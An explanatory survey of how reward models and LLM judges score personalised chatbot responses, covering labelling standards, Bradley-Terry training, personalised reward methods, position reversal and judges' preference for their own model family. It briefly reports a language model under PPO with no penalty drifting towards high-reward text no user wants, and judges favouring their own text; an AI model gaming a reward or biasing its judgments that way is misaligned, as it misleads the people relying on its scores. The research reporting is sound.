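# Reward models and LLM judges as scorers of personalised responses: reliability and model-family preference

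## What is being scored and what counts as a correct score

A personalised response is meant to suit one user's needs or tastes, not the average user's. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask a chatbot how an adult beginner should learn the piano. One response sets out a year's plan of scales, sight-reading and graded exams. The other explains how to play two favourite songs from their chords and leave everything else for later. Ben prefers the plan because he wants to pass an exam, while Ana prefers the songs because she wants to play at her daughter's wedding in ten weeks. Neither is mistaken, so no single verdict on which response is better can be right for both.

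Researchers who tailor responses to users need to know whether the tailoring worked. The user is the best judge, as Salemi and Zamani point out in *LaMP-QA* (2025), but going back to the same user for every new experiment is expensive and often impossible. So researchers mostly have another AI model score the responses.

Reward models and LLM judges can both score personalised responses. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, typically on many pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, so that it can score new responses. A scalar reward model outputs a single number, while a generative one writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, that a researcher prompts to score a response or pick the better of two. Generative reward models and LLM judges can overlap. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao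 and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash among its generative reward models, but both are general-purpose models working from a prompt, so they are also LLM judges. Either kind of scorer may also receive a user profile, which is information about the user such as demographics, past questions or earlier choices.

Scorers also differ in whether they evaluate responses separately or together. A scalar reward model reads the question with each response separately and gives each response a numerical score, and the higher score wins. A generative reward model usually reads both responses together and picks a winner. A judge can work either way, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing 10 chatbots takes 45 pairings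 and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Scoring responses one at a time avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, assume that each user u has a hidden function R(u, q, r), which measures how much u values response r to question q. Researchers can't observe R. They can only observe which of two responses the user chooses, which reveals whether R(u, q, r1) − R(u, q, r2) is positive or negative. If r1 is the plan and r2 is the songs, the difference is positive for Ben and negative for Ana. A scorer that knows nothing about the user instead computes some s(q, r), so s(q, r1) − s(q, r2) has the same sign for every user.

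This limits how accurate such a scorer can be. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the scorer picks the response labelled as preferred, and guessing gives 50%. If 70 out of 100 people who ask about the piano prefer the plan, a scorer with no information about them can reach 70% by always picking the plan, but it can't do better. It would then be wrong about the other 30, who are the people personalisation is mainly for. *CoPA*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, mined real cases in which an individual's choice overrode the consensus of a community, and used them to build a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles.

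### Four standards of correctness

Accuracy always means accuracy against some label, and researchers in this field use four quite different ones.

The most direct standard for a correct score is the user's own choice. Ana reads both responses and picks the songs. Her choice is a first-person label, meaning a preference stated by the user for whom the response was written. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) reasonably call first-person evaluation the gold standard for personalisation. But Salemi and Zamani object that a user only chooses among the responses on the screen, so the winner may be far from what she would have liked best. The choice also doesn't show why she made it. Ana may have liked the advice, or she may have liked that it was short, and Ryan and colleagues count this uncertainty among the main difficulties of learning from such data.

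When the user isn't available, an outside rater can read the user's profile and guess what they prefer. This guess is called a third-person label. If Ana's profile showed a retired accountant who has asked about tax rules and train timetables, a sensible rater would guess that she wants the plan. Dong and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses are on 300 items from OpinionQA, a dataset of real answers to opinion polls. Three crowd workers read a description of each respondent and guessed the answer, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time. A scorer that always agreed with the majority would therefore have been wrong about the actual person in more than a third of cases. The figure may be different for chatbot responses, but the cause that Dong and colleagues suggest probably still applies. They suggest that profiles often lack the relevant facts; for example, knowing that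 somebody is a doctor doesn't help much in guessing what they like to drink.

A user rubric is an explicit list of what a particular user wants from the answer to a question. Salemi and Zamani take theirs from the description that people write under a question on a forum. A language model gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points for each item, and the final score is the average after halving each item's points. Suppose Ana's description asks for something she can play in ten weeks, without sheet music, on a small keyboard. If the songs response earns 2, 2 and 0, its score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The plan earns 0, 0 and 2, for a score of 0.33. The higher score matches Ana's choice, and the points for each item show why. But if she had mentioned only the keyboard, the plan would have won by 1 to 0, and she would still have preferred the songs. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people leave things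 out of their descriptions, and their score covers only the needs that the user stated.

The oldest of these standards is similarity to text that the user wrote. *LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, introduced seven personalised tasks, four of which ask a model to generate text. Researchers commonly score such tasks with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and word sequences an output shares with a reference text. *LongLaMP* (2024) took the same approach to longer writing, and *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) still reported ROUGE on LaMP tasks. Similarity to Ana's writing is a sensible standard when a model drafts an email in her name, but much less so when it answers her question. Ana writes long posts with numbered points, and the plan is also long and numbered, so it looks more like her own prose than the response she wanted does.

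Ana's choice and her rubric favour the songs, while the outsider and the similarity measure favour the plan. A scorer could therefore be right by two of these standards and wrong by the other two on the same pair of responses. An accuracy figure means very little unless the reader knows which label was used to calculate it.

### Where the labels come from

Three datasets supply many of the labels in this field.

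Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two models and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million a year later.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) presents 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant first completed a detailed survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave, then rated responses to their own prompts on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

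LaMP-QA consists of questions from the forum network StackExchange. Salemi and Zamani kept only those whose best answer depends on who is asking. Each test question comes with a profile, made up of the asker's earlier posts, and a rubric of about five points that a language model extracted from the asker's own description.

Arena and PRISM both provide first-person labels. In Arena, people choose between two responses, because Chiang and colleagues saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale. In PRISM, people rate responses on a slider. Kirk and colleagues preferred this because it records how strongly someone feels, and because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They accept that a slider is noisier and that one person's 70 may be another's 85. PRISM participants also said in a survey which qualities they valued in a language model, and their answers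 correlated only weakly with the qualities that, after each conversation, they said had driven their choice. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the task design may be partly responsible, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about predicting choices from what people say about themselves in general.

Two test sets built from these sources have nearly identical names. PersonalRewardBench, from Ryan and colleagues, uses the real choices of 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users to test whether a scorer can predict what a person picked. Personalized RewardBench, from Ma and colleagues, starts from LaMP-QA and has a language model write one response that satisfies the user's rubric, a list of stated needs, and one that violates it. It tests whether a scorer favours the response that satisfies the rubric.

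### Three parts of reliability

A reliable scorer can mean one whose scores match the user's judgments, stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, or don't depend on which model wrote the text. A scorer can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

When users label the responses themselves, pairwise accuracy measures how often the scorer prefers the same response as the user. Researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects this agreement for chance.

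A scorer should also be stable, meaning that it picks the same winner whichever order the two responses appear in. Judges often change their pick when the order is swapped, which is called position reversal. On personalised responses from LaMP-QA, Salemi and Zamani found that a judge from the Qwen 2.5 series did so in 78% of cases. On general chat, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in 55.4% of pairs across judges from four developers. A judge that reverses this often is unreliable whatever its average accuracy. But a stable scorer can still be wrong. One that always picks the longer response would never change its pick, and it would give Ana the plan every time. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swaps from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that this might not make it more accurate.

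Neutrality concerns the model family, a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. Self-preference is a judge's support for text it generated beyond what the text's quality explains. Family preference is the same extra support from a scorer for text from its own family. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B wrote the piano plan and a Qwen model wrote the songs response, extra support for the plan would be self-preference if Llama 3.1 8B were the judge, and family preference if the larger Llama 3.1 70B were.

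Studies can easily confuse family preference with self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers answers to medical questions, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. One of those two answers came from the judge's own model, and the figure for that answer alone was 1.22 places, so the average doesn't show whether judges favoured the other model in their family or only their own. Awuni and colleagues avoid the problem because none of their judges scores its own text, and *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the two effects separately. None of these three studies concerns personalised responses.

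The phrase "than its quality explains" matters in both definitions because a fair judge, including a Qwen judge, will favour Qwen models if they write better answers. For a personalised response, quality has to include fit to the user. If Ana likes the way Qwen models write, a Qwen judge that picks their text for her is correct.

### How judges became the default

Much of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs. Where both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time,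 and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement rate was 87%.

This result caught on because human votes are slow and costly, and word-overlap measures such as ROUGE work badly on open-ended questions. LLM judging cost little, its verdicts came with explanations, and it seemed to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Personalisation researchers also adopted it, often without adequate validation according to Dong and colleagues, whose own tests found lower agreement on personal preferences.

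The 85% figure, however, excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on each pair in both orders and counted a reversed verdict as a tie, which left 859 of 1,343 votes on the first-turn answers. With ties and reversals included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where chance is 33%. Agreement also rose with the performance gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for close competitors to nearly 100% for mismatched ones. The pool included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so many of the pairs were mismatched.

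When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning, and the rater was willing to switch in 34% of cases. Switching is reasonable if the question is which answer is better in general, since the rater may have missed an error. For personalisation, it would be odd to change Ana's label because a judge had argued well for the plan.

Later studies of Arena votes, which still cover general chat, report lower agreement. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 votes on responses from 20 leading models. The best scorer they tested, an ensemble of judges, matched 68.6% of the votes on hard prompts. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as the voter 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement where both named a winner. Part of the drop from 87% may come from how verdicts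 were counted, since GPT-4.1 was shown each pair in only one order and verdicts that would have changed with the order stayed in the total. The models had probably also become more evenly matched. When both responses are good, a vote depends more on the particular voter's taste, which a judge given no information about the voter cannot predict.

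## How reward models score a response for a particular user

Reward models, like LLM judges, have difficulty scoring for individual taste, and for reward models the problem starts in training. Most scalar reward models are trained using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which developers usually apply as if everyone had the same preferences. Researchers have found several ways to include the user in the formula, but the resulting models don't always outperform one that ignores the user.

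### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If response 1 has reward R1 and response 2 has reward R2, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with another reward.

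For each labelled pair in the training data, the model computes a reward for each response, and the formula converts the two rewards into a probability for the choice the person made. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 users compare a short response with a long one, and 60 of them prefer the short one. If the developers pool these choices, the model learns a single gap d between the two rewards for all 100 users. A larger d makes the 60 choices more probable and the other 40 less probable. The best fit makes the predicted probability equal the observed share, so 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.6 and d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model therefore gives the short response a higher reward for everybody and ranks the pair wrongly for 40 users. More data with the same split doesn't help, because 60,000 users out of 100,000 produce the same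 gap.

The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 users were undecided and each picked the short response 60% of the time. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry model allows for noise in people's choices but not for people who want different things. Pooled training therefore treats the choices of the 40 users in the minority as mistakes. The labels also don't record how much a choice mattered, so a mild preference among the majority can outweigh a serious need among the minority.

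### Adding the user to the reward

Most personalised reward models keep the Bradley-Terry formula and change what goes into it. The reward for response r to question q becomes R(q, r, z), where z is a short list of numbers that represents the user. Developers train the main part of the model on choices from many users. For each new user, they keep that part fixed and estimate only z, which takes far less data than training a whole model.

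In variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, a network called an encoder estimates z from several pairs that one user has labelled. Its output is a probability distribution over possible values of z. The reward network then scores a response using a value drawn from this distribution. The system is trained to make the user's labels probable, with a penalty when the distribution strays far from a common starting point. If Ana has picked the quick, practical answer in three earlier pairs, the encoder should place her near users who made similar choices, and the reward network should then score the songs above the plan. A wide distribution means that the estimate for her is still uncertain. Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose which pair to show a user next, so that the user has to label fewer pairs.

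*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on the ideal point model, an older idea from psychology. Each response is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point in the same space, and the user prefers whichever response is closer to it. Locating every user's ideal point separately would take a lot of data, so PAL learns a small number K of prototype users and describes each real user as a weighted average of them, with weights that add up to 1. If one prototype likes structured courses and another likes quick results, Ana might be 10% the first and 90% the second. For a new user, PAL needs to learn only K weights, and until she has made any choices it can use the average of everyone it has already seen. PAL can't represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than those of all the prototypes, because a weighted average always lies between them.

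*LoRe* (2025) mixes rewards instead of ideal points. A shared network gives each response several basic scores, and the user's weights combine them into one reward. Suppose there are two basic scores, one for thoroughness and one for quick results. The plan gets 3 and 1, and the songs get 1 and 3. If Ben's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, his reward is 2.6 for the plan and 1.4 for the songs. Ana's weights are reversed, so her rewards are too. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each of them has a 77% chance of choosing the response with the higher reward. In a real model, the basic scores are learned in training and have no names, and they may not correspond to qualities like thoroughness.

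*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), or GPO, has no separate step for estimating z. It was designed for groups of people, such as different populations answering the same survey. GPO splits each training group's answers at random, shows some to a transformer and trains it to predict the rest. After training on many groups, the transformer can make predictions for a new one from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Ma and colleagues later used GPO for individual users.

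### Writing out the user's criteria

Generative reward models write out what they infer the user wants before they score any responses. This text can give a researcher a reason why one response scored higher, which scores alone don't provide.

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a model that reads the user's earlier choices and the new question. It writes a short description of the user, derives a set of weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. The criteria depend on the question as well as the user. In one example, a user asks for music recommendations, and the criteria give 30 points out of 100 to helpfulness and 20 to accuracy. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for immoral acts, accuracy and nuance together get 25 points, and a new criterion, willingness to explore several viewpoints, gets 15.

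P-GenRM's training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote and the researchers filtered. The second uses reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for giving the user's chosen response the higher score, and up to half a point if an LLM judge finds that its reasoning covers the preferences the user stated. If users hadn't stated any, another model inferred some from their history. The third stage adds a growing share of difficult pairs and rewards only correct results.

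Before the last stage, removing the judge's half point lowered accuracy on the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench only from 71.1% to 70.2%. Most of the model's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on writing criteria that match what the user said, and a convincing description of Ana doesn't prove that the model has understood her.

P-GenRM can also repeat an evaluation and average the scores, then add an average score based on the histories of similar users. With 16 evaluations from the user's own history and 8 from similar users, accuracy on the Arena data rose from 72.7% to 75.9%. With 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell to 72.6%, and using only similar users' histories gave 66.9%.

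*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to reason before it scores, but its users supply only one to three samples of their own writing and no labelled pairs, so the researchers build the pairs themselves. The better response in each pair is another text by the same author, or a copy of a sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse one is a text by someone else, a loosely related text from a language model, or a language model's imitation of the author. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, then writes a comparison of the two, and the researchers discard any comparison that favours the worse one.

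The model first learns to imitate the comparisons that remain. In reinforcement learning, it then gets +1 for scoring the right response higher, 0 for not doing so and −1 for output in the wrong format. On news articles by authors it had never seen, accuracy rose from 77.6% for the original 7B model to 86.1% after imitation and 93.8% after both steps. These figures measure whether the model can recognise an author's style. They are weak evidence of whether it can predict which answer that author would like to receive, and Li and colleagues tested the method only on writing style.

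### How few choices each user supplies

All these methods have very little data about each user. P-GenRM uses three labelled pairs per user. Its accuracy on the Arena data rose from 59.8% with one pair to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth pair added nothing. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) had an average of 14.5 pairs for each new user in PRISM, and had 100 for each new user in TLDR, a dataset of summaries in which users differ on one simple matter of style.

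Three choices, each between two responses, can form only eight patterns, so on their own they can divide users into at most eight groups. A personalised reward model therefore has to learn nearly everything else from other people's data.

Ma and colleagues' test set, Personalized RewardBench, has only one question per user and no earlier labelled pairs. To run PAL on it, they replaced the learned user weights with a small network that predicts the weights from the user's five most recent posts. For VPL, they put a description of the user into the prompt. Their results for these two methods therefore apply to altered versions, run without the earlier labelled pairs that the originals rely on.

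### Personalised models against a pooled one

Rezk and colleagues trained personalised and pooled reward models on the same data, starting from the same small language model. On PRISM, the pooled model, trained on everybody's choices together, had the highest pairwise accuracy, 77.9%, although a personalised model should do better if personalisation works. The best personalised model, PReF, which also combines shared basic scores with weights for each user, reached 74.3%.

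Those figures come from a single test pair for each of 139 users, so chance alone could move them by several points. On all the test pairs from new users, the pooled model scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%. Both scores are much lower and the gap is half the size, but the pooled model still leads. Using a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues also found that VPL, PAL and GPO scored between 5 and 7 points below a pooled Bradley-Terry model on PRISM, although P-GenRM scored 2 points above it.

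On TLDR, by contrast, the pooled model scored 73.7%, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%. Personalised models can work when users fall into two distinct groups and each supplies many labels. PRISM users disagree in many more ways and supply far fewer labels.

Rezk and colleagues offer two explanations for the success that earlier papers reported on PRISM. They say the PReF study didn't use the participants' real choices. PReF needs many users to judge the same pair, which rarely happens in PRISM, so its developers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 50 users' preferences for each pair. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results, because of a problem in how its developers prepared the data.

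Their comparison has limitations too. They redesigned part of PReF, and they trained one version of LoRe from scratch, although its developers had started from a strong existing reward model. The base model for PRISM had only 0.5 billion parameters. Improved versions of these methods might do better, but anyone who proposes one should at least show that it beats a pooled model on real choices.

### From ranking responses to producing them

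Researchers also use reward models to steer what a language model writes. Training a language model for every user would be too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied a cheaper method called reward-guided decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of each token's reward for that user to its log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

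To test whether accurate reward models are good guides, Rezk and colleagues applied this combined score to pairs that users had labelled. They call the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher "policy accuracy". They then compared policy accuracy with ordinary accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the two measures rank every two methods in the same order. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

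On TLDR, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Ignoring ties, the two measures agreed on the order of two methods only about 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. Only eight methods have both figures on TLDR, so the tau values there are rough, but some of the reversals are large. A simple baseline with a small separate network for each user beat VPL by 8 points as a ranker but trailed it by 5 or 6 points as a guide to the largest model. As guides, both did worse than the language model without guidance. LoRe was the exception, scoring 82.6% as a ranker and about 81% as a guide.

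These problems may arise partly because most reward models learn from finished responses, while guided decoding needs rewards for unfinished ones. But Rezk and colleagues found similar problems with GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual tokens.

Ranking two existing responses correctly doesn't show that a model can write a good one. To test writing as well, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' own papers. The preferred title for an abstract is the one its author wrote, and the rejected title belongs to another paper with a similar abstract. They first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but simple classifiers could spot these without learning anything about preferences. Researchers can also have a model write a title for an abstract and measure how closely it matches the author's.

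Ranking accuracy was again a poor predictor of how closely the generated titles matched the real ones. LoRe ranked 65.6% of pairs correctly and the pooled model 85.0%. But when each guided a 7B language model, the titles had almost the same ROUGE-1 score, which measures the words they share with the real titles. The score was 45.97 with LoRe, 45.96 with the pooled model and 45.5 without guidance. Across all methods and model sizes, the correlation between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative.

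A much simpler method, in-context learning, scored higher than the reward models. Rezk and colleagues put eight of the author's earlier choices into the prompt and let the language model infer the author's preferences from them. With the 7B model this scored 47.4, and choosing the most relevant examples raised it to 48.9, about 3 points above the best reward model. The advantage appeared only in models with at least 3 billion parameters. In the 0.5B model, the examples made the titles slightly worse.

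Pref-LaMP is a narrow test of personal taste, though. The rejected title describes a different paper, so a reward model can often pick the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. The pooled model reaches 85% this way without knowing anything about the author. The examples in the prompt may also have helped partly by showing what academic titles look like. Still, the experiment gives good reason to try a few examples in the prompt before building a personalised reward model.

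### Choosing among finished responses

Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy as a guide, at least on their own test set. They used each of six scalar reward models, three from the Skywork series and three from InternLM2, in two ways to improve a 0.5B language model. None of the reward models received information about the user.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses, here 16, and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains the language model to write responses that earn higher rewards. Qwen2.5 32B then scored the resulting responses against each user's rubric. The accuracy figures in the table below are averages over the test set's three subject areas, with ranks in brackets.

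| Reward model | Accuracy on Personalized RewardBench | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |
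| No reward model | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the final scores was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their test set faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use.

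InternLM2 1.8B strongly affects the result. It scored close to chance on the test set but came second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations across the other five models would be 0.70 and 0.90. It still belongs in the analysis, because a researcher who chose by accuracy would have rejected the second-best model available. Its results may differ because the test set pairs two well-written responses from Gemini 3 Flash, while a 0.5B model's responses vary a lot in basic competence. A reward model could then do well in practice by avoiding the bad responses, even if it couldn't tell which of two good ones suited the user.

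The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench were lower still, between 0.03 and 0.14. But this comparison favours Personalized RewardBench, because user rubrics determine both its labels and the final scores, while PersonalRewardBench uses people's actual choices.

In best-of-N sampling, all six reward models improved on the unaided language model. PPO was much less predictable. For example, using InternLM2 20B as the reward model cut the score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.007. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, but Ma and colleagues set it to zero. The language model could therefore drift towards anything that earned a high reward, including text that no user would want.

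### Why a reward model shouldn't grade its own work

This kind of failure does not show up if the reward model that guided the responses also evaluates them. Researchers have often tested guided generation this way, by counting how often the reward model scores the guided response above the unguided one. Rezk and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pref-LaMP with the 7B language model. The pooled reward model scored the guided title higher in 99.9% of cases, and GenARM did so in 99.8%. Measured against the real titles, guidance from the pooled model raised ROUGE-1 by half a point, and guidance from GenARM lowered it slightly. A third reward model, which averages its reward over all the tokens, scored the guided title higher in 84.4% of cases, although its guidance lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.5 to 38.9.

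Testing guided decoding with the same reward model that guided it is circular. The method selects text with a high reward, so the finished text will nearly always score well, whatever the reward model has learned. Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned that Ana likes numbered lists. Guided decoding produces more of them, the reward goes up, and the researchers report an improvement, although Ana likes the response less than before. Best-of-N has the same problem, since the response with the highest reward out of 16 will beat a typical one on that reward. Pairwise accuracy on users' earlier choices avoids the problem because the reward model wasn't used to produce those responses.

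Another option is to have different models score the results. When Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train an 8B language model, they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how well its responses suited each user. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, higher than either of the 70B-class models they tested without this training. The three raters were themselves LLM judges, so the result depends on how well they can tell what a particular user wants.

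## How language-model judges score a response for a particular user

Unlike a personalised reward model, an LLM judge usually isn't trained on many users' choices before it scores responses for a particular user. It has learned general standards for a good answer, and it can only use information about the user that is in the prompt.

### Inside a judging prompt

The prompt that Dong and colleagues wrote for PRISM is a simple example. It begins with an instruction to select the response the user would most likely prefer, followed by the user profile, the question, response A and response B. The judge then names A or B and adds a certainty score from 1 to 100.

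Ana's profile would list her age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment status, education, marital status and religion. The question would be how an adult beginner should learn the piano, with the plan as response A and the songs as response B. The judge might reply "A" with a certainty of 65.

This prompt contains no criteria, so the judge has to infer what a person with Ana's profile would want from piano advice and how much each preference should count. Other researchers supply the criteria. Salemi and Zamani have a judge mark the response against each item in the user's rubric. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the judge one response and one rule about the user, and it answers only yes or no. A formula then combines the answers, so the judge never has to weigh one rule against another.

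Some prompts also tell the judge to ignore its own preferences. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to copy the pattern in one person's earlier judgments and not to apply its own criteria. A judge may not be able to follow that instruction fully, especially when the earlier judgments don't show how the person would judge the new case.

The judge's verdict can be a letter, a score, or a yes or no, and some formats also allow a tie. Dong and colleagues tested a tie option and advise against it, because the models rarely chose it even when the user had no clear preference. They recommend asking the model to rate its certainty instead, so that researchers can decide how many doubtful verdicts to discard.

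### Ways of describing the user

Demographics are the easiest description to collect, because the answers to one short survey can be reused for every question a person asks. But Ana's age and religion have little to do with how she wants to learn the piano. A free-text persona can be more specific, for instance by describing her as practical, short of time and fond of quick results. She could write it herself, or a language model could write it from her earlier choices, as in Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe. Either way, the writer has to guess which facts will matter for her future questions.

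Researchers can also show the judge Ana's past choices instead of a summary. This keeps all the detail, but the judge has to infer her reasons.

A user rubric removes much of this guesswork, but it covers only one question, so Ana would need a new rubric for her next question.

### What a demographic profile is worth

In 2024, Dong and colleagues gave four models a profile and two texts, and compared each verdict with what the person had chosen or written. The table shows the results for GPT-4 (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o). A verdict counts as confident if its certainty was at least 80.

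| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | Agreement with the user | Agreement without the profile | Confident verdicts | Agreement on confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot response that the user rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% | 120 of 991 | 90.8% |
| OpinionQA | The answer that a respondent gave to a poll question | 63.5% | 57.5% | 480 of 3,015 | 80.4% |
| Empathetic Conversations | The essay that a person wrote about a news article | 59.1% | 49.8% | 4 of 506 | 100% |
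| Personal Reddit | The post that a person wrote | 94.6% | – | 243 of 523 | 94.2% |

Guessing gives 50% on every dataset. Only PRISM concerns a user's choice between chatbot responses. OpinionQA is about people's opinions, and the last two datasets require the judge to identify an author, so the figures for these three datasets are only indirect evidence about personalised responses.

For PRISM, Dong and colleagues took the first 1,000 samples and used only the opening turn of each conversation. They left out pairs whose two responses the user had rated within 10 points of each other, refusals, and responses written by the judge's own model. They also shuffled the order of the two responses.

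Personal Reddit is by far the easiest of the four because its posts contain clues to personal facts. Its creators designed it to test whether a model could infer those facts. Somebody who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, for example, was probably a teenager around 1990. If the profile gives a matching age and the other post has no such clue, the judge only has to notice the match. Dong and colleagues doubt that this counts as personalisation, and compare it to checking whether one text follows from another. Without Personal Reddit, GPT-4's average agreement falls from 72.5% to 65.1%.

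They attribute the low scores elsewhere to persona sparsity, a lack of relevant facts in the profiles. Empathetic Conversations is a clear example, even though its profiles include personality traits as well as demographics. Its articles are mostly very negative and people respond to them in similar ways, so knowing someone's income or extraversion doesn't help much in picking out their essay.

A comparison of models supports this explanation. On PRISM, Llama 3 70B agreed with users 72.2% of the time and Cohere's Command R+ 72.0%, almost the same as GPT-4. On OpinionQA, these three models were within two points of one another. Only GPT-3.5 was clearly worse, at 65.6% on PRISM and 56.9% on OpinionQA. If the judge's ability were the main limit, the scores of three quite different models would probably be further apart.

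People given the same information did about as well as GPT-4. On the 300 OpinionQA items that outside raters also judged, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the raters' majority vote and 59.6% for individual raters. Two raters who read the same profile agreed in about 60% of cases.

All four models are now well over two years old, so these figures shouldn't be used to estimate the accuracy of current judges. A newer model may pick up connections that GPT-4 missed, but it still can't infer Ana's wedding from her age and religion.

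On PRISM, the profile raised agreement only from 68.5% to 72.8%, so most of the judge's success came from knowing which response people in general would prefer. The 72.8% is therefore weak evidence that the judge understands individual users. (Dong and colleagues' caption attributes this comparison to Command R+, but the figures with the profile are the ones they report for GPT-4.)

### Keeping only confident verdicts

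Because many profiles are uninformative, Dong and colleagues suggest trusting the judge only when it reports high certainty. This at first appears to work very well, raising agreement on PRISM from 72.8% to 90.8%, although their printed count of 108 correct out of 120 gives 90.0%.

Only 12% of the PRISM verdicts reached the confidence threshold, and agreement on the other 88% was 70.3%. A researcher who starts with 991 pairs and keeps 120 can no longer measure small differences between two systems. If each system won about half of those 120 pairs, the margin of error on its win rate would be roughly plus or minus 9 percentage points. Getting 500 confident verdicts would take more than 4,000 pairs.

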